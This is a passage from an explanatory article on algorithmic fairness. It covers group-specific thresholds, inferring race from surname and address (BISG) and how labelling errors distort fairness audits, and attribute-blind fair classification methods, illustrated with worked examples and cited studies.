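| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Gives each group a threshold that predicts success for half of it | 15,485 | 16% | 9% |

Two methods, reject option and bias mitigation, applied their corrections to the wrong group. The researchers' implementations of both treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Bias mitigation raised the international figure to 96%, so the college would miss 77% of struggling international students instead of 56%. The same thing happened in all 20 repetitions with different random seeds.

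The mistake came from using a group's size as a sign of disadvantage, not from missing data, since the college had recorded residency for everyone. When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lowest rate of predicted success, reject option reduced the gap in that rate from 16 points to about 9, while bias mitigation changed no predictions. The new rule is not obviously right either, because a struggling student who is predicted to succeed gets no help, and by that measure international students were already worse off.

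Adjusting for gender caused a different problem. The method that uses bias scores predicted success for almost everyone, which brought the rates of correctly predicted success for women and men to nearly 100%, within half a point of each other. But the share of struggling women whom the college would miss rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. McConvey and her co-authors call this "fairness theatre", in which the measure on the college's dashboard improves but students are no better off, or are worse off.

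Group-balanced conformal prediction comes closest to the separate thresholds that Hardt and his colleagues proposed, although it aims for demographic parity. It missed far fewer struggling students, but only because it flagged about half of all students. Much of this result follows from the researchers' choice to predict success for exactly half of each group. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The unadjusted model flagged about 18% of students overall, so thresholds that flagged 18% of each group would have needed no extra advisers. The study did not test such thresholds, or the standard method of choosing a threshold for each group to equalise true positive rates.

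The study is also limited to one college, and the researchers could not check whether their replica makes the same predictions as the real system. They expect the general patterns to recur elsewhere, but not the exact error rates. Students who transferred to another college or left for financial reasons were counted as failures. The college had also helped some students in the past without recording which ones, so some may have succeeded because they were flagged. Each adjustment dealt with only one attribute, so the results don't show how it affected, for example, older international women.

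### People who already have a decision

Repairing past records and improving the threshold help only people who are assessed later. If the old rule has already turned someone down or overlooked them, the organisation has to review the decision or offer redress.

A review can sometimes go ahead without data on group membership. In the worked example, lowering B's cut-off from 60 to 50 affects people who scored between 50 and 59. There are 72 such people in B, 20 of them sick, and 50 in A, 10 of them sick. A hospital that doesn't know who belongs to B can invite all 122 for a check-up. This would mean 50 more check-ups than a review limited to B, but it would also find the 10 sick people in A. This approach is practical when the band is narrow and check-ups are cheap, and it avoids treating people with the same score differently.

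Reviews also depend on timing. A lender can reconsider an application months later, although the applicant may by then have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. A hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days has almost no time to correct a decision, because any patient it should have called last year has already come back or recovered. Once it is too late to act, the organisation can only offer an explanation, an apology or compensation. It also needs to have kept the old scores and decisions to identify the people whom the new threshold would have treated differently.

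## Setting thresholds with inferred membership

An organisation that cannot ask people their race, or link its records to a file that contains it, can still infer it. US regulators, lenders and health plans have done this for years, mostly from names and addresses. An organisation can use these guesses to fill in every missing label in the tuning sample and to assign each new person to a group when it makes a decision. Some guesses will be wrong, and their effect on the thresholds depends on who is mislabelled.

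### Guessing race from a surname and an address

The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers published in 2008 and 2009 for studying racial differences in health care. It combines two sets of US census figures: the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and where people of each race live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula, in which r is a race, s a surname and g an area:

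P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / [the sum of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) over every race r′]

Here P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in the area, not the share of the area's residents who are of race r. Suppose 40% of people with some surname are Black and 60% are white, and an area is home to 3 in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 100,000 of its white residents. The probability that someone in the area with this surname is Black is then (0.4 × 3)/(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. A later version, BIFSG, also multiplies by a factor for the first name.

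The formula is correct only if surname and address are independent among people of the same race, so that P(g | r, s) = P(g | r). This is often untrue, because relatives who share a surname tend to live near each other. Broad racial categories strengthen the dependence. "Asian", for example, includes people with Vietnamese surnames and people with Indian surnames, who may live in different places.

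BISG produces probabilities, so analysts have to assign each person to a group before they can apply separate thresholds. They can choose the most probable group, or assign only people whose probability for a group exceeds some level, such as 80%, and drop the rest. If they only want to estimate a group's rates, they can skip the assignment and count the person in the example as 67% Black and 33% white.

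Xin and her co-authors compared BIFSG's most probable group with the self-reported race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. The two matched for 81% of voters. BIFSG labelled 91% of white voters correctly, but it labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white. The paper gives an accuracy of 74% for Black voters, but that is the share of people labelled Black who had reported being Black. The 65% matters just as much when each group has its own threshold, because the other 35% of Black voters would get another group's threshold.

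### What random errors do to the thresholds

In the worked example, groups A and B each had 100 sick people. At a common cut-off of 60, the true positive rate was 80% in A and 60% in B, and B needed a cut-off of 50 to reach 80%. Suppose the hospital has to guess membership and mislabels a random 20% of each group as the other. The 100 sick people labelled A then include 80 from A, of whom the cut-off of 60 flags 64, and 20 from B, of whom it flags 12, for a true positive rate of 76%. The same calculation for people labelled B gives 64%, so the hospital sees a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

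| Cut-offs | Labelled A | Labelled B | Really in A | Really in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for everyone | 76% | 64% | 80% | 60% |
| 60 if labelled A, 50 if labelled B | 76% | 82% | 82% | 76% |
| 60 if labelled A; if labelled B, 50 for a random two-thirds and 60 for the rest | 76% | 76% | 81% | 71% |

Even if the hospital knows the right cut-offs, applying them by guessed label leaves a true gap of 6 points in A's favor. Of the 20 sick people in B with the wrong label, four score between 50 and 59 and miss a flag they should have had. Two sick people in A gain a flag because they are also mislabeled. In the hospital's own figures, however, B appears to be 6 points ahead.

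A hospital that relied on those figures would therefore lower B's cut-off less, stopping when the two labelled groups matched, as in the last row. Its audit would then show no gap, although the real gap would still be nearly 11 points.

With random errors, a simple formula connects the two gaps:

visible gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of sick people labelled A who really belong to B, and b is the share labelled B who really belong to A. Both are 20% in the example, which gives 20 × 0.6 = 12. If the hospital knew a and b, it could divide the visible gap by 0.6 and recover the true one, but it would need a sample of people whose real membership it also knew.

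By the same formula, guessing works badly for small groups. Suppose there are 90 sick people in A and 10 in B, and the guess is wrong for 20% of each. The people labelled B are then 8 from B and 18 from A, so b is 69%, while a is about 3%. The measured gap is less than 6 points, although the true gap is 20. If the hospital has to guess several attributes at once, the errors compound.

### When errors in the tuning sample are harmless

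Labelling errors matter less if the organisation guesses only for past records and knows the real group of each new person. A hospital that has only just started asking for ethnicity is in this position. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, analyse the version of equalised odds that starts from a model's yes-or-no decisions, with two groups. They prove that adjusting the decisions with partly wrong labels cannot widen the gap in either true positive rates or false positive rates, provided that two conditions hold:

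- Independence. Among people with the same outcome and the same true group, the model flags those with a wrong label as often as those with a right one.
- Limited errors. For each outcome, the two groups' error rates add up to no more than 100%, and neither reaches 100% by itself.

The proof also gives a limit on what remains:

new gap ≤ old gap × (a + b)

with a and b calculated separately for people with and without the outcome. In the worked example, a + b is 40%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 8 or less. Carrying out the adjustment on the decisions made at a cut-off of 60 brings A's true positive rate down from 80% to about 67%, while B's stays at 60%. With accurate labels A's would have fallen all the way to 60%. The wrong labels make the original decisions look fairer than they are, so the method changes them less.

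The method needs a limit on errors because labels that are wrong too often reverse the apparent gap between the groups. If the two error rates add up to 100%, both labelled groups contain the same mix of people and the labels carry no information. If the guess is wrong for 60% of each group, people labelled A have a true positive rate of 68% and people labelled B have 72%. The hospital would wrongly conclude that B was better off and take flags away from B.

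Independence is needed because even a few labelling errors can mislead if they fall on people with particular scores. In a counterexample by Awasthi and colleagues, a model flags 65% of the people with the outcome in one group and 60% in the other. It flags nobody without the outcome. The only labelling errors are among people with the outcome in the better-off group whom the model missed, 15% of whom carry the other group's label. These errors affect only about 5 in every 100 people with the outcome in the better-off group, but they raise that group's measured rate to 69% and lower the other's to 57%. To close this apparent gap of nearly 12 points, the method cancels about one flag in six in the better-off group. That group's true rate falls to 54%, so a gap of 5 points becomes a gap of 6 in the opposite direction.

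Awasthi and his co-authors also tested the method on 1,885 people whose gender they guessed from two personality scores, with 40% of the guesses wrong. The model predicted whether someone had used a given drug in the past decade. At that error rate, the theorem guarantees removing only about a fifth of a gap, and the gains were modest. For amphetamines, the gap in true positive rates fell from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the gap in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, since the gap also grew when they used the correct genders. In a separate test on income data, they introduced errors only in the records of people the model had misclassified, and even a moderate number of these errors made the gap between groups much larger.

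The theorem doesn't cover group membership guessed at the time of decision, more than two groups, or equal opportunity by itself. The researchers expect they could extend it to more groups and to equal opportunity.

### Why addresses break the independence condition

Awasthi and his co-authors think independence is very plausible if an organisation guesses race from surnames and predicts creditworthiness from income. That may be roughly true of surnames alone, but BISG also uses addresses, and where people live is closely related to their income, health and credit history. A Black applicant in a mostly white suburb is more likely than other Black applicants to be mislabelled, and also more likely to have a high credit score, because such suburbs tend to be richer. The label and the score are then related even among Black applicants who would repay.

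*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports this pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. Lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often in areas where their own group predominated, which is where a guess based on address labels them correctly. The records don't include defaults, so they can't show whether the pattern holds among people who would repay, which is what the condition requires. The pattern probably does hold among them, because income and credit history also affect their chances of approval.

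Errors of this kind can make a gap look larger instead of smaller. In the worked example, suppose that 16 of the 20 mislabeled sick people from B score at least 60, as would be typical of A, but only 12 of the 20 from A do, as would be typical of B. The visible rates are then 84% and 56%, a gap of 28 points. With random errors at the same 20% rate in each group, the hospital would have seen a gap of 12 points.

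### Overestimates and underestimates

Guessed labels can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is. Chen and colleagues work out which error to expect when the gap is in the share of applicants a lender approves. The same reasoning applies to true positive rates if only applicants who would repay are counted.

In one hypothetical example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the numbers reversed. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who labels everyone with their neighbourhood's larger group finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

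In another version, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. In the rich area it approves 80% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of everyone else, and in the poor area it approves 30% and 20%. The disadvantaged group still has a lower approval rate overall because a larger share of its members live in the poor area. The true gap is 10 points, but labelling people by neighbourhood gives an estimate of 46 points.

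Using the probabilities as weights avoids some of this error. In the first version, counting each resident of the rich area as 70% advantaged and 30% disadvantaged gives the correct gap of 40 points. This works because the lender treats neighbours alike, so group and decision are independent once the address is known. (Awasthi et al. instead require the label and the decision to be independent once the outcome and the true group are known.) The weights also fail when the lender doesn't treat neighbours alike. In the second version, they give a gap of about 18 points instead of 10. If the lender favoured the advantaged group within each area, the estimated gap would be too small.

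On the mortgage data, labels based on address alone overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weights understated them. Raising the probability required for a label from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The error was smaller at 50% because two opposite errors partly cancelled out, and Chen and his co-authors warn against relying on this elsewhere.

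The true gap lay between the two figures for these mortgages, but this is not always so. For the lender that favours the disadvantaged group, both methods overstate the true gap of 10 points.

### Voters and insurance premiums

Many real audits use regression, which compares groups while holding other factors constant. Xin and her co-authors tested how guessed race affects such an audit by matching the North Carolina voters to car insurance prices. They collected average monthly premiums by age and gender for the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. All the premiums were for an imaginary driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then assigned each voter the premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender.

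| Compared with white voters | Gap by reported race | Gap if the guess only mixed the groups | Gap by guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The middle column shows only the effect from the A and B example. The researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race, then compared those averages across guessed groups. White voters, who face the lowest premiums, make up 22% of the people labelled Black and pull that group's average down. This effect alone would hide about a third of the gap between Black and white voters.

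The guess and the premium also both depend on the postal code. In areas where one group predominates, BIFSG assigns too many residents to that group. The people it labels Black therefore live disproportionately in areas with a large Black population, where premiums are higher. This more than reverses the first effect for Black voters, and the estimated gap is 29% too large. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the estimated gaps are too small. Adjusting for age, gender and each area's income, poverty and unemployment reduces the gap for Black voters to $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by guessed race, so the estimate is still too large.

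Xin and colleagues conclude that guessed race is not a neutral substitute for reported race. Their data probably exaggerate the problem, because each voter's premium depends only on postal code, age and gender. A real premium also reflects driving history, credit and the type of car, so it is less closely tied to address. The amounts are also small, a few dollars a month. But the study shows why relying on a single correction factor is risky, since guessed race overstated the gap for one group and understated it for two others.

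### Gaps that the data can only bound

All of these estimates need some assumption about how group and decision are related among people with the same name or address. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) examine what the data can establish without such an assumption. In their setting, the organisation has one file with scores, decisions and outcomes, and another, such as the census, with group membership. Both files contain names or addresses, but individual records can't be matched between them.

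Suppose 60% of the applicants from a neighbourhood belong to A and 40% to B, and the lender approves 70% of them. The share who are both in A and approved must be at least 60% + 70% − 100%, or 30%, and at most 60%. In general,

max(P(A) + P(approved) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and approved) ≤ min(P(A), P(approved))

If the share is 30%, the lender approved half of A and all of B. If it is 60%, the lender approved all of A and a quarter of B. The approval gap could be anywhere from 50 percentage points in B's favour to 75 in A's favour. More applicants from the same neighbourhood would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty doesn't come from sampling. True positive rates are even harder to determine, since the lender also doesn't know how many of the people who would repay belong to each group.

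The range narrows when the shared information predicts either the group or the decision very well. If everyone in a neighbourhood belongs to one group, for example, each resident's group is known. Kallus and his co-authors calculated the ranges for two real datasets to see how often this helps.

The mortgage study used 14,903 applications and inferred race from county, income or both. The estimated ranges for the gaps in approval rates contained the true gaps, but every range also included zero. Adding income to county made hardly any difference. The public file has no surnames, so the study could not test BISG, which would probably do somewhat better.

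The second dataset covered 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. An algorithm recommended a high or low dose, and the true positive rate was the share of patients needing a high dose who were recommended one. Certain genetic variants predict both a patient's race and the right dose. Using these variants, the researchers could establish without further assumptions that the true positive rate was lower for Asian patients than for other patients. When they added data on each patient's other medicines, they also found that the rate was higher for Black patients than for everyone else combined. They could not tell whether it was higher for Black patients or for white patients.

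A lender has no genetic data and usually has to infer group membership from names and addresses. If the possible gaps between groups range from well below zero to well above it, the lender doesn't know which group should have the lower threshold, let alone how much lower. Kallus and colleagues argue that any single estimate is then spurious, and that reporting the whole range at least makes the uncertainty clear.

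### Fair between guessed groups, unfair between real ones

Equalising rates between the guessed groups may not equalise them between the real groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) gives counterexamples for demographic parity, even when the guess is always the most probable group given the available data.

In one example, 80% of the first group have a feature value between 0 and 0.5, and the rest have a value between 0.75 and 1. Everyone in the second group has a value above 0.5. The best guess of membership therefore assigns people below 0.5 to the first group and people above it to the second. The predictions are then adjusted so that both guessed groups have the same distribution, from 0.3 to 0.8. With a threshold of 0.55, 60% of the actual first group and 40% of the actual second would be accepted, but a check by guessed group would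 find no difference.

In another counterexample, a rule is perfectly fair when it uses people's real group membership, and half of each group gets a prediction of at least 0.625. When the rule uses the best guess of membership instead, that share stays at 50% in one group but falls to 25% in the other, because half of the second group's members look more like the first group and receive the wrong adjustment.

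Generali Lince and colleagues could find no earlier proof of the result, which they call folklore because specialists already took it to be true. Both examples concern shares of people rather than error rates. The A and B example shows the same failure for true positive rates, since the cut-offs that gave both labelled groups a rate of 76% left the real groups almost 11 points apart. The researchers propose a rule that uses the probability of membership instead of a hard guess, which is possible when the tuning sample has real labels. They do not conclude that fairness is impossible without knowing each new person's group.

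### Ally and its borrowers

The most prominent case of using guessed race to compensate people for past decisions involved Ally, a US bank that finances car loans. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers harmed by discriminatory loan pricing, as part of a $98 million settlement. The law generally bars car lenders from asking about race, so Ally's files did not record which borrowers were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The analysis behind the settlement used BISG to estimate race. Similar cases against Honda's finance company, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota's finance company followed in 2015 and 2016.

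The method became politically contentious, and in 2015 Republican staff of a House of Representatives committee published a report calling it "junk science". Critics could cite mortgage studies that checked BISG's guesses against recorded race and found that it tended to exaggerate gaps. One was prepared for a lenders' trade association, but independent work reached a similar conclusion. Chen and his co-authors, writing partly in response to this dispute, explain how such exaggeration can arise and why it is not inevitable.

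When compensating borrowers, guessing group membership works much better for estimating the total harm to a group than for deciding whom to pay. Estimating the total requires only averages, in which some errors cancel out and analysts can correct others, while deciding whom to pay requires a label for each borrower. If a lender made equal payments to everyone whom BIFSG labelled Black in a population like North Carolina's voters, 22% of the money would go to white people, and about 35% of Black people would get nothing. Those left out would mostly have less typical names or live in areas with few Black residents, and they may have been overcharged as much as those who were paid.

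A lender could ask likely recipients to confirm their race, which would prevent most of the wrong payments but would not find the people the guess had missed. It could instead pay everyone whose loan cost more than their credit record justified, whatever their race. That would cost more, but it would reach every overcharged borrower without guessing anyone's race. The hospital that invited all 122 people in a band of scores for a check-up took the same approach.

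### Whether a rough estimate is better than none

Defenders of inferring group membership reply that the alternative is usually to measure nothing. If no one may ask about race or infer it, a lender could overcharge Black borrowers for decades without anyone finding out. In their survey of fairness with incomplete data, Wang and colleagues acknowledge the errors but consider inferred groups valuable for assessing fairness and guiding decisions. Insurance regulators seem to agree, since they contemplate inferring race when insurers don't have it, both in Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers' models and in a New York circular on the same subject.

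This is a good reason to use guessed membership to decide where to investigate. A large gap that appears under several methods justifies the cost of surveying a random sample of people about their real membership. A small measured gap is less informative, since a real gap of 20 points can look like 6 when the group is small. Xin and her co-authors similarly recommend treating these tests as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They also suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on people's real membership and run the tests without revealing it to the insurer.

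The argument is weaker for choosing thresholds. An organisation without an estimate can keep its common threshold, whereas a misleading estimate may lead it to widen the gap or penalise the wrong group. Before relying on guessed labels in the tuning sample, it should obtain real membership for at least a few hundred people. It can then check whether, among people with the same true group and outcome, those whose group was guessed wrongly have similar scores to the rest. If they do, and new people will state their own group, the theorem by Awasthi and his co-authors gives some assurance that the adjustment will help.

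Guessing a new person's group to choose their threshold is the hardest use of inferred membership to defend. A sick patient in B whose name and address are more typical of A would face A's stricter cut-off, and could not correct the mistake without knowing that the hospital had guessed. US lenders also face a legal obstacle. Chen and his co-authors point out that regulators use guessed race to test for unequal effects, but lenders may not use it to make decisions.

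## Decision rules that do not see membership

A lender that knows the race of its past borrowers but not of new applicants can work out separate thresholds but cannot apply them. If the cut-offs were 620 for white applicants and 580 for Black applicants, the lender would not know whether to accept someone who scored 600. Guessing the applicant's group would bring back the labelling errors that make inferred membership unreliable. The lender can instead use an attribute-blind rule, which gives two people with the same features the same chance of acceptance, whatever their groups.

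The simplest blind rule is a common threshold, but in general it cannot equalise error rates, because the organisation can adjust only one number and each change moves both groups' rates. In the worked example, A's true positive rate is higher than B's at every cut-off except those that flag everyone or nobody. To do better, the hospital needs other features that help predict each patient's group.

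### A threshold for each person

Yang, Huang and Chang (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, derive the least costly blind rule that keeps the gaps between groups within a chosen limit. It compares each person's risk with a threshold that depends on that person's features. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, had found the same form for a single attribute with two values. The rule flags someone if

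η(x) > c + Σ b(y, m) × [λ(m) − Λ × a(m)] × γ(y, m, x)

where the sum covers every combination of outcome y and group m.

- η(x) is the person's risk, P(Y = 1 | X = x). Here x is everything the organisation knows about the person except their group.
- c is the threshold that minimises cost when there is no fairness requirement.
- γ(y, m, x) is P(Y = y, S = m | X = x) / P(Y = y, S = m), where S is the group. A value of 3 means that someone with these features is three times as likely as the average person to belong to group m and have outcome y.
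- λ(m) is a price on the difference between group m's rate and the overall rate. It can be negative. Λ is the sum of these prices.
- a(m) and b(y, m) depend on the fairness criterion. For equal opportunity, a(m) is group m's share of all the people with the outcome, and b is 1 when y = 1 and 0 otherwise.

The formula comes from adding up the effects of each flag. Flagging someone with features x changes the expected loss by c − η(x), where the losses from one false positive and one false negative are scaled to sum to 1. It also raises group m's true positive rate in proportion to γ(1, m, x). Both effects add up across people, so finding the rule with the lowest expected loss is a linear program, as it was for separate thresholds. Linear programming theory lets the organisation replace the limit on the gaps with a set of weights and then decide each case separately. It flags a person if the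 expected reduction in loss, η(x) − c, is greater than the flag's weighted effect on the gaps. If the two are equal, it can flag at random.

Other criteria change only the weights. Equal false positive rates use the probability of belonging to each group and not having the outcome. Equalised odds uses these probabilities and those of belonging to each group and having the outcome, with separate multipliers for each set. Demographic parity does not depend on the outcome, so its weights are P(S = m | X = x) / P(S = m).

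### Two clinics

Suppose the hospital in the worked example doesn't know a new patient's group but does know which of two clinics they attend. Most of group A goes to East and most of group B to West. A missed case is three times as harmful as a false alarm, so c is 25%.

| Clinic and score | A: sick, healthy | B: sick, healthy | Risk | Threshold | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, 70 or more | 48, 16 | 8, 4 | 74% | 67% | Yes |
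| East, 60–69 | 16, 16 | 4, 6 | 48% | 48% | Half, at random |
| East, 50–59 | 8, 32 | 4, 10 | 22% | 31% | No |
| East, below 50 | 8, 256 | 4, 60 | 4% | 26% | No |
| West, 70 or more | 12, 4 | 32, 16 | 69% | 0% | Yes |
| West, 60–69 | 4, 4 | 16, 22 | 43% | 4% | Yes |
| West, 50–59 | 2, 8 | 16, 42 | 26% | 9% | Yes |
| West, below 50 | 2, 64 | 16, 240 | 6% | 22% | No |

Of the 42 East patients who score between 60 and 69, 16 are sick members of A and 4 are sick members of B. So γ is (16/42)/0.1, or 3.8, for A and (4/42)/0.1, or 0.95, for B. The multipliers that equalise the true positive rates are 0.079 for A and −0.079 for B, so Λ is zero. The threshold for these patients is therefore 25% + 0.079 × (3.8 − 0.95), or about 48%.

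| Rule | True positive rate (A, B) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off of 60 | 80%, 60% | 268 |
| Cheapest blind rule, with no fairness requirement | 82%, 76% | 264 |
| Cheapest blind rule with equal opportunity | 74%, 74% | 283 |
| Separate cut-offs for A and B | 80%, 80% | 260 |

Knowing the clinic narrows the gap from 20 points to 6, because it improves the estimate of each patient's risk. Closing the remaining gap means not flagging East patients with a risk of 48%. Both groups then have a lower true positive rate than they would with separate cut-offs, and the total cost is higher.

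If the hospital learns each patient's group, the personal thresholds collapse into one constant threshold per group. For a patient in group s, γ is zero for every other group and η/P(Y = 1, S = s) for their own. The condition becomes η > c + kη, where k is the group's weight, λ(s) − Λ × a(s), divided by P(Y = 1, S = s). This is the same as

η > c / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. If k were 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, for example, the thresholds would be 31% and 21%. In the worked example the cheapest separate cut-offs already equalise the true positive rates, so k is zero for both groups and each has a threshold of 25%.

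To fit the rule, an organisation needs past records that contain features, outcomes and true group membership. It trains one model to estimate risk and another to estimate the joint probability of each group and outcome, then searches for penalty weights that bring the gap within the limit. To apply the rule to a new person, the organisation needs only that person's features.

Yang and colleagues tested the rule on COMPAS and on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. In most cases it balanced accuracy and fairness better than rival methods, especially when it had no access to group membership. The 2025 extended version of *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* reports that, for every fair method, withholding membership made more difference on COMPAS than on Adult. This is probably because COMPAS has far fewer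 records for estimating the probabilities.

### Reversing decisions by bias score

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, turn the same idea into a procedure for correcting an existing model's decisions. With two groups, 0 and 1, and demographic parity as the aim, it works as follows:

1. The main model estimates each person's probability of the outcome, and the organisation provisionally flags everyone above 50%.
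2. A second model estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group. The organisation divides each probability by that group's share of the population and subtracts the result for group 1 from the result for group 0. The difference, d, is positive for people who look more like members of group 0.
3. The bias score is d/(2q − 1) for people with a provisional flag and −d/(2q − 1) for everyone else, where q is the estimated probability that the provisional decision is correct.
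4. On a validation set with known outcomes and groups, the organisation sorts people by bias score and reverses decisions one at a time, starting from the end that narrows the gap. It keeps the most accurate stopping point at which the gap is within the limit.
5. For a new person, it computes the bias score and reverses the provisional decision if the score lies beyond that point.

Dividing by 2q − 1 makes uncertain decisions change first. Suppose two people are provisionally flagged and seem equally likely to belong to the favoured group, but one has a 55% chance of the outcome and the other 90%. The first person's bias score is eight times as high. When both kinds of mistake count equally, these reversals give the same decisions as the personal thresholds of Yang and his co-authors.

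Equal opportunity also needs one bias score per person, but the second model must estimate group and outcome jointly. Equalised odds needs two bias scores, one for people with the outcome and one for people without it. The procedure reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two scores is large enough.

On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute and 5,000 validation records, the method was more accurate than one that constrains training, and its gaps on new data stayed near or below their limits. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute and 1,056 validation records, it still outperformed that method. But for demographic parity it did worse than a method that had access to group membership, and its gaps on new data were well above the limits.

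The third dataset, CelebA, contains about 200,000 photographs of faces, with labels such as "attractive" and "big nose". In this table the gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, in percentage points:

| Label and groups | No adjustment: accuracy, gap | Limit of 5 points: accuracy, gap | Hardt's method: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, by sex | 81.9%, 23.8 | 80.1%, 2.2 | 71.7%, 3.8 |
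| Big nose, by sex | 84.1%, 44.9 | 83.3%, 4.3 | 78.2%, 0.5 |
| Bags under eyes, by age | 85.6%, 13.7 | 85.1%, 5.4 | 81.7%, 1.6 |

The best rule with access to membership can always ignore it, so it is at least as good as the best blind rule. This test therefore does not show that a rule works better without membership. The comparison was also uneven, because the version of Hardt's method used here aimed for exact equality while the bias scores were allowed a tolerance. Cruz and Hardt criticised this kind of comparison. Faces also reveal sex clearly. In one of the tests, the second model identified it correctly more than 95% of the time, so the rule was not given sex but had an accurate estimate of it.

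The second model does not have to be trained on the organisation's own data. When predicting whether a photograph was labelled "attractive", Chen, Klochkov and Liu replaced it with CLIP, a general model that matches images to captions, and compared each photograph with phrases such as "a photo of Attractive Male". With a limit of 5 points, the gap between the sexes fell from 24.1 to 1.0 points, and accuracy fell from 81.6% to 79.9%.

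The validation set must still contain true group membership, which protects the method from the main danger of guessed labels. Under some technical conditions, a poor second model lowers accuracy, but how far the gap can exceed its limit depends only on the size of the validation set. Closing the gap can still hurt people. When McConvey and her co-authors applied bias scores to student records, they found that the college would have missed many more struggling students.

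### Averaging over both values of the attribute

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a method for models that take the protected attribute as an input. It runs the model twice for each person, once with each value of the attribute, and averages the two predictions:

new score = ½ × [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

If a model gives a loan applicant a 70% chance of repaying as a man and 60% as a woman, the method averages the two and gives the applicant 65%. The organisation doesn't need to know the applicant's sex, and it doesn't need a tuning sample because there are no thresholds to fit. It does need a model that was trained on records that included sex and that lets it enter either value. To check whether the method has worked, it also needs outcomes and true group membership for a test sample.

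Averaging removes the attribute's direct effect on the score but not its indirect effect through other features. The proof that it achieves demographic parity therefore assumes that those features are independent of the group, which is rarely true. On Adult, with logistic regression, the gap between women and men in the share flagged fell from 18.7 to 11.6 points, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.3%. With a random forest, the gap fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points, probably because the forest relied mostly on other features. On COMPAS, with logistic regression, the gap between racial groups was still 16.3 points, down from 23.6.

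Arévalo and Oliva also give an upper bound on the remaining equalised odds gap: half the average difference between f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) among people with the same outcome. They suggest using it to certify a model, but the bound can't hold in general. If a model ignores the attribute, the two predictions are identical and the bound is zero, but other features can still make its scores differ between groups. Measuring the gap directly is safer. The method also handles only attributes with two values. A US lender that used it would first have to explain why its credit model takes sex as an input.

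### Features that stand in for the group

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object that any rule that uses group membership in training but not when deciding brings membership back through other features. To narrow a gap between groups, such a rule has to favour people who look like members of the disadvantaged group, so it can help non-members who share the group's typical traits and miss members who don't.

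They illustrate this with invented hiring data. An employer has always hired based on work experience. Men have more experience on average, and women tend to have longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates does so by rewarding long hair. It rejects several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair is short, and hires some less experienced men because theirs is long.

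A second test used about 9,000 real applications to a computer science master's programme. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The fairness constraint changed 43 decisions in the test data from admission to rejection, five of them for women. It could raise women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% with accuracy just under one percentage point lower.

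The researchers also prove that if a blind rule and a rule with separate thresholds flag the same share of each group, the blind rule is never more accurate. Separate thresholds on the true risk preserve the order of people within each group, whereas a blind rule may not. Their proofs cover demographic parity and looser versions of it, but the two clinics show the same problem under equal opportunity. The ten B patients at East who score between 60 and 69 have a 40% risk and a 50% chance of being flagged, while the ten A patients at West who score between 50 and 59 have a 20% risk and are all flagged.

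Even the best possible blind rule infers group membership, so better design would not remove this problem. Generali Lince and colleagues make this point about predicted amounts, such as salaries, under demographic parity, drawing on Divol and Gaucher's *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024).

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how a gender-blind admissions rule could, through its choice of features, favour applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. A rule meant to help women would then disadvantage a woman who wanted to enter a male-dominated field.

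### Legal and practical replies

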